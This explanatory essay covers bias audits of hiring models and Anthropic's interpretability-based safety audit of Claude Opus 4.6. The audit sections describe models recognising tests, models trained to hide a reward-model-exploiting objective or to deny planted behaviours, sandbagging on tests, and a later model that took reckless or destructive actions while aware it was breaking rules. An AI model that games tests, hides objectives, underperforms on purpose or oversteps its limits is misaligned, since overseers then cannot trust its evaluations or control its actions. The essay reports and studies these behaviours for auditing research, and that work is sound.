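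The problem also occurs when the question contains no artificial hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that when models are asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answer yes to both and give a coherent argument each time.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate the search for factors that influence a model's hiring and similar decisions but are missing from its reasoning. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers run both versions through the model under test and count the pairs where the decision differs.

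Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researchers test gender on 1,000 résumés. The model accepts 60 of them only with a woman's name and 20 only with a man's. Random variation alone would produce roughly equal numbers, so this is good evidence that the model prefers women, whose acceptance rate is 4 percentage points higher. Another language model then checks the first model's reasoning for those 80 résumés. If the reasoning cites gender for 8 of them, or 10%, the researchers call the bias *unverbalized*, because 10% is below their limit of 30%. They ignore the other 920 résumés, where gender didn't change the decision.

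The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, every model had at least one unverbalized bias about race or gender, typically of 3 to 5 points. Again, all of these favoured women or minorities. The method also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish although the job didn't require it, a preference nobody had thought to look for. To check the method, the researchers instructed another model to follow secret preferences, and the method detected 85% of them. It can't detect a bias that the first model never proposes.

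Training a model to reason doesn't seem to reduce the number of biases it leaves unmentioned. On loan applications, QwQ-32B had as many of these unverbalized biases as a similar model without that training. Models do differ in how often they mention an attribute, though. One attribute related to race came up in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. Grok's reasoning about one applicant included the inference, based on her name, that she probably belongs to an underrepresented minority.

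A mention isn't necessarily faithful either. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning sometimes describes an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts that as a mention, but the sentence would be false if the background had changed the decision. An employer who reads such a sentence might be more reassured than one who reads nothing about race.

In these experiments, researchers infer the model's real reason from changes in its answer. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers knew the reason in advance because they had trained a small model to decide loan applications by a simple rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality, but its reasoning rarely mentioned nationality as a factor.

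### Why the text can leave out the cause

A model may need to write out steps to solve a hard problem, so the text has to contain at least some of the reasoning that produces the answer. Karvonen and Marks point out that résumé screening is different. A model can decide yes or no without writing anything, and there is a plausible argument for either answer.

Even in arithmetic, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model comparing the product of 2 and 3 with their sum. The model writes that the sum is 23, then correctly concludes that 6 is greater than 5. If it had used the sum it wrote, it would have concluded that the sum was greater.

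A model's activations may contain information missing from its text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought when applied before the model had written any reasoning, and better when applied afterwards. Developers also read activations in safety audits of their own models.

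### Removing race and gender from the activations

Because instructions against bias had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change the model's internal calculation. The activations at each layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. When it does, moving the point along that direction changes how strongly the concept is present.

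The researchers needed the directions for race and gender. They used a set of invented decision scenarios from 2023, which contained no real résumés, and did the following at every layer:

1. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and, separately, for texts about white people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much that number typically varies. They then rescaled the result to length 1, which gave the direction u.
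3. They calculated how far along u each group's average lies, and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction u. The formula moves v to the midpoint along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. They did the same for gender.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8), and let the group averages lie at 5 and 1 along u, so b is 3. One version of a résumé produces the activation (7, 1), which lies at 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. The formula subtracts 2u and gives (5.8, −0.6). The same résumé under another name produces (4.6, −2.2), which lies at 1. The formula adds 2u and also gives (5.8, −0.6). The two versions differed only along u, so the rest of the model now processes them identically.

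Setting the activations to zero would have been simpler, but in early trials it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

With Meta's details in the prompt, the edit reduced the average racial gap from 11.6 points to −0.6 for Mistral, from 10.3 to 0.2 for Gemma-3 12B, from 3.8 to 0.5 for Gemma-3 27B, and from 2.1 to −0.5 for Gemma-2. A negative gap means the model favoured white candidates. The edit also worked when the researchers removed names and signalled race through membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. It reduced gaps of up to 7.6 points to about 2 or less. Since the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways, this is good evidence that they capture something fairly general.

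Some gaps were larger than the averages suggest. The paper puts the remaining bias below 2.5% in all cases, but its tables show that under single instructions Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points in one test and white candidates by 4.5 in another. With Meta's details, the edit also raised the share of candidates that model accepted from 53.5% to 67% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points. The other three models lost about 1 point or less on the knowledge test.

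The researchers didn't compare the edit with further training, which might have worked as well. They also tested it only on the four models whose weights are public. An employer who pays for access to Claude or GPT can't edit the model's activations and would have to ask the vendor to do it.

### Looking for bias by steering

Researchers who can move activations to a neutral point can also push them away from it and see whether the decision changes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use this as an audit in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They remove explicit mentions of gender from a loan application, move the activations to a neutral point, and then push them in steps from the masculine end of the gender direction to the feminine end. They take the slope of the model's output across those steps as its sensitivity to gender.

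On credit applications, changing the stated gender altered Llama-3.1-8B's estimate of a bad risk by only 0.7 points, while steering gave a sensitivity of 5.1. In both tests, the model rated women as safer. The researchers then repeated the test without steering, replacing the stated gender with first names that almost only women or almost only men have, and the gap was 4.3 points. This supports the steering result, but it also shows that someone with only query access could have found most of the bias by choosing better inputs.

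Steering scores can also be hard to interpret. In an invented criminal case, pushing a legal model called Saul-7B towards the "Black" end of a direction derived from dialect raised convictions by a score of 19.7. Using a direction derived from other texts gave a score of 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. Steering shows that something associated with race can change the decision, but it doesn't reliably predict how the model will treat an actual person.

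Other researchers have found this kind of hidden dependence in models whose outputs look fair. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined mortgage decisions that were equal across racial groups. Pushing the activations for white applicants towards those for Black applicants changed the decisions, while the reverse had much less effect. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) studied a direction in the model's activations that represents expertise. Pushing Gemma-2-2B along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 24.8%. Mentioning a person's demographic group also shifted the model's activations along this direction, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the shifts for race and gender were statistically significant.

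A dependence that never affects a decision is not unfair to anyone. But an employer has reason to care about it, because a new prompt may cause it to affect decisions, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added a page about company culture. An internal audit is most useful for showing where to test further.

### Do different groups get different explanations?

A model could make fair decisions and still explain them better to some people than to others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios about jobs, medical care, credit and legal risk. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Veldanda varied the person's group, usually by changing the name, and compared the two justifications on eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty.

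All eight differed significantly, but this result means little because Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference. A justification that was 10 words longer for one group counted the same as one that was 10 words shorter. Any rewording produces a difference above zero, so comparing two white-sounding names would probably have produced one too, but the study did not make that comparison.

The results that show which group got more are more informative. Women got justifications about 17 words longer than men's, with slightly more separate reasons. Muslims got about one and a half fewer reasons than Christians, though that result comes from only eight scenarios. None of the differences between racial minorities and white people was significant. With 25 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance, so the four that did are only suggestive. Telling the models to give everyone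 equally detailed explanations didn't significantly reduce the differences in length.

### Newer models

Karvonen and Marks tested models that are now old. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had a callback rate 2.1 percentage points higher for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

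Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points.

This is encouraging, but both teams used short prompts that did not describe the company's culture, and the older models also looked nearly fair with prompts like these. Neither audit shows whether the new models would be fair with the more detailed prompts on which the older ones failed.

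Vohra and Ravikiran also show how an audit can go wrong. When they gave a model four copies of one application under different names, it ranked them all equal and, when asked the purpose of the request, usually described a fairness test. It rarely described one when the applications differed in quality, as real ones do. Candidates listed first had an advantage at least as large as any the researchers measured for race or gender. In one of their own checks, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the researchers then noticed that they had assigned different applications to the two groups.

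### What an employer can rely on

The simplest and most useful test for an employer is to run a few hundred past applications under different names through its real prompt, including the company description and any line about selectivity, and count the interviews. The employer has to repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the model. The test needs only query access, and researchers found all the gaps in hiring decisions this way.

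Reading the model's reasons is no substitute for comparing interview rates between groups. A manager could approve a hundred sensible explanations, each consistent with its résumé, while the model recommended one group for interview 9 percentage points more often than another. Internal access helped the researchers repair the model. They had to find where it represented race and neutralise that representation, but they didn't have to explain how the model used race to reach a decision. An employer without internal access can remove names and pronouns from résumés first, but the college experiment shows that other details can reveal the same information.

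The model's paragraph is also a poor way to meet a legal duty to explain. European law requires an account of the procedure that the company actually applied to the person's data. If an employer sent Todd Baker the model's reasons, he might modernise his résumé, even though a different name and pronouns would have been enough to get him an interview. He would have no reason to suspect discrimination, so he would be less likely to contest the decision than if he had received no explanation.

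The model's paragraph might still be partly true, since a better format might also have got him the interview. The employer can find out by correcting the format and running the application again, several times if the answers vary. If the decision changes, the employer can truthfully tell him that correcting the format changed it, which is a counterfactual explanation. The model's paragraph is then useful as a list of changes to test, though that list would never have included changing his name.

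## The safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6

An employer can test a hiring model by running old applications through it under different names. A developer testing whether a language model would sabotage its work has to stage the situation, and the model may detect this. Vohra and Ravikiran saw a harmless example when a model given four copies of one job application usually described the task as a fairness test. If a model behaves well only when it classifies a situation as a test, good results don't show that it is safe.

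Anthropic had to deal with this before it released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, in February 2026. Its researchers tested how the model behaved and also read and altered the model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, describes what they found.

### When the model recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing an early version. It saw no attempt to sabotage safety research. It also measured how often the model brought up the possibility of a test, and how well it could recognise one when asked:

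| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the second row. The newest model was the best at recognising tests and the least likely to mention them, so anyone who relied on its remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

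By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo saw no egregious behaviour, but decided that it would learn little without much more work, and gave no formal assessment.

More realistic tests help to some extent. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester the instructions, tools and code that real users work with. Its tests' score for passing as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Perfect imitation would presumably score about 50%, so the tests remained fairly easy to spot.

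Even if the model recognises a test, that doesn't prove it would behave differently outside one. Anthropic checked this with steering, the method that Cyberey and colleagues used on loan decisions. The researchers found a direction for being tested by comparing a prompt about an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one about an AI having a conversation. They then steered the model away from that direction during simulated conversations.

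The model then mentioned tests less and cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Its rate of bad behaviour stayed near zero in separate tests for blackmail and research sabotage. Only one of the four directions had a clear effect, so the result depends a good deal on how the idea of a test was defined.

Anthropic offers two readings, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it appeared in the tests. Or noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the researchers had removed a useful skill.

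### Turning activations into text

The audit also used a tool that the system card calls an "activation oracle". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the tool works and gives it its current name.

A natural language autoencoder turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activations from one layer at one token (a word or part of a word) and writes a description. The *reconstructor* receives only that description and tries to produce the original activations. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error:

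L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ], where z = V(h)

Here h is the list of activations, V is the verbalizer, z is the description it writes and R is the reconstructor. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed activations, and E means the average over many texts and descriptions. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write descriptions that led to a good reconstruction.

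To judge the result, the researchers compare this error with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always answers with the average activations, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

If the average answer has an error of 0.5 and the trained reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this step alone, the models explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. But the verbalizer had begun by imitating another model's guesses,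 so its descriptions would sound plausible whether or not they were right.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote about sitting up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The vodka does not seem to have been the cause. The descriptions already mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the vodka came up, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In four more conversations, the descriptions named Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish long before the model switched to it.

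The model seemed to focus heavily on inferring the user's "real" language, which suggested a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated users' messages into English but left the replies in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the team later found training examples of this kind.

The descriptions were useful here because they suggested where to look, and the proof then came from the training data. They probably weren't necessary, since a developer who kept seeing Russian replies to English messages could have searched the training data for such replies.

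Another case shows how internal evidence can mislead. The researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The team examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into recurring features, and found features associated with deception. On their own, these suggested that the model had lied. The researchers then traced how the features affected one another, and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and that this answer had outweighed the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had given its answer. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't intended to deceive, though it seemed to register the mismatch afterwards.

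### Suspicion the model didn't voice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to count how often Opus 4.6's activations represented the idea that it was being tested when the model didn't say so. They took 16 evaluations, picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and had another model read the descriptions for those tokens. They counted a response if at least one description referred to a test.

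The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion more than 5% of the time in only one evaluation, a staged opportunity for blackmail.

The 5% threshold is based on ordinary use, where the method flagged 2 of 50 coding conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true rate in ordinary use could be from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The method also magnifies small grading errors, because it counts a response as suspicious if just one of its 50 descriptions is. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag nearly 5% of responses by mistake.

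Nobody can observe whether the model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it doesn't show that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

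The blackmail test gives particular reason for caution, because the measured rate there was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. This is apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Yet in February, using the same kind of sample, Anthropic had reported very high rates of unvoiced suspicion on its blackmail test. The measured rate seems to depend heavily on the version of the tool and on how the grader judges the descriptions.

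### Are the descriptions faithful?

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. False claims are usually related to the passage's subject, and the descriptions get broad themes right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The share of false claims didn't fall during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

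The reconstruction provides a check that most post-hoc explanations lack, since a description that left out everything important couldn't be used to reconstruct the activations. However, it checks the description as a whole. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Even a surrogate that fits a stroke model almost perfectly can miss the flaw that matters, and these descriptions fit less well.

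There is some evidence against a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

The strongest evidence comes from editing the descriptions. When asked to continue a rhyme about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", the model ends the next line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and shifted the model's activations along the difference between the two outputs. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. That might only show that an edit containing "mouse" makes the word "mouse" more likely. In a second test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers although the user had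 asked for an odd one. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which is harder to explain as an edit making its own words more likely.

The verbalizer is itself a large neural network that nobody can follow, and it could infer things that the activations don't contain. Better training may not remove this problem, which is the regress that worried Durán and Jongsma. Buijsman's reply doesn't help here, because nobody can check "the model suspects a test" by rerunning the model. Even a true description covers only what the activations represent at one point, not how the model uses it to reach an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes in the descriptions and then confirming them by other methods.

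### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have to plant a hidden fault to find out whether an audit can catch it. In 2025 Samuel Marks, who later co-wrote the résumé study, and colleagues planted one in a language model. They had it read invented research about 52 errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to this research, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

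Four teams who didn't know any of this looked for the problem. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Either the weights or the data might have been enough, so the result isn't clear evidence that access to the model's internals helps. A team can find the invented research by searching the training data for "reward model", without looking at any activations.

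Teams of people can play such a game only once, so Anthropic built AI agents to replace them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents did best when they had both internal tools and a search of the training data. But their sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data had included the invented research, so it may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine.

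A natural language autoencoder can work even if its own training texts don't include the invented research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs only on general texts, and agents using it found the objective without access to the model's training data. But it started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained some information about the invented research. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read a description of this as a known bias of reward models. However, the researchers had picked a layer where earlier work had located the idea. An autoencoder for a later layer revealed individual biases but never their connection to reward models, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't be sure which layer to read.

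One planted fault is also a narrow test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which didn't use the models' internals, raised this to 58.0%. It wrote many varied openings and let the model continue them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format.

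Internal tools helped with some models and made things worse with others, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. One tool steered the models towards honesty and cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind added more than about 2 points. Agents also failed to follow up on good evidence. One tool showed that a model was representing the format of programming contests, which was closely related to its habit of faking solutions to pass tests, but the agents kept asking it general questions about puzzles and code.

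An outside auditor may have trouble using the tool that worked best, because customers often can't make a commercial model continue plain text. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped letting customers write the start of the model's answers, because people had used this to get around its safeguards. Auditors who never see the weights may still need more access than customers get.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. Audits without access to the models' internals succeeded much more often when the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Karvonen and Marks found no such mentions in their hiring models, which suggests that biases like those would be hard to find by conversation alone.

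Audits also work well against models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

Audits are harder when a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to do worse on tests than they could, and another team had to work out which. The second team classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could also train the models. Coin tosses would have got two or three right. Probes that read the models' activations were more promising than conversation, but they also raised false alarms about harmless models that the first team had given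 odd habits. Five models are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result is far from a guarantee that an audit would catch a model hiding its abilities.

### Could reading a model's internals guarantee safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that understanding models' internals had become urgent because people might soon have to rely on very powerful systems without knowing how they work. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. The usual argument for this hope is that a deceptive model can output whatever we want to hear, but its activations would be much harder to fake.

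Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to hold this view. Nanda now thinks its supporters judge behavioural tests more strictly than internal methods. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, every current tool leaves part of the activations unexplained, and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable against a system far more intelligent than people, but still wants to use both because each may catch what the other misses.

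How much internal checks add to behavioural tests depends on whether both miss the same models. Suppose the tests miss 20% of dangerous models and the internal checks miss 50%. If the misses are unrelated, only 10% of dangerous models get past both. If the internal checks miss every model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 20%.

The misses are probably partly unrelated, because developers put great effort into making a model's answers friendly and harmless and much less into shaping its activations. The activations may therefore reveal things the answers don't. The unvoiced suspicion in Opus 4.6 is consistent with this. But the advantage could disappear if developers started training models to look good on the internal tools as well.

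Other defenders of interpretability have a more ambitious reply to Nanda. They argue that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out anything hidden in the rest. But the best explanations so far have covered perhaps 20% to 50% of very small parts of a model.

In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. In December it announced that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead work on practical tasks where it could measure success. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that full understanding was still worth pursuing, because an honest model and one that is pretending may behave identically in every test and differ only in their internal mechanisms. Gao also expects real understanding to carry over to future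 systems better than methods tuned to present ones.

AuditBench supports Nanda on current tools, since the best of those it tested needed no access to a model's internals. It can't refute Gao, whose argument is about tools that nobody has built yet. In the meantime, testing how well tools find planted faults seems sensible even for someone who shares Gao's aim, because it would show when deeper understanding had started to help.

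### What decided the release

Anthropic found problems in Opus 4.6, but none, by any method, that were serious enough to affect its decision to release the model. One of the main questions was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Its test scores had roughly reached the company's warning line, so Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job. Analysis of the model's internals explained odd behaviour and gave some reassurance that the model had no hidden motives, but no decision seems to have depended on it.

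In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its activations indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so. Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, but the activations made an innocent mistake less likely. This matters for choosing a remedy, because repeating the rules won't do much to improve a model that already knows them.

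When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests.
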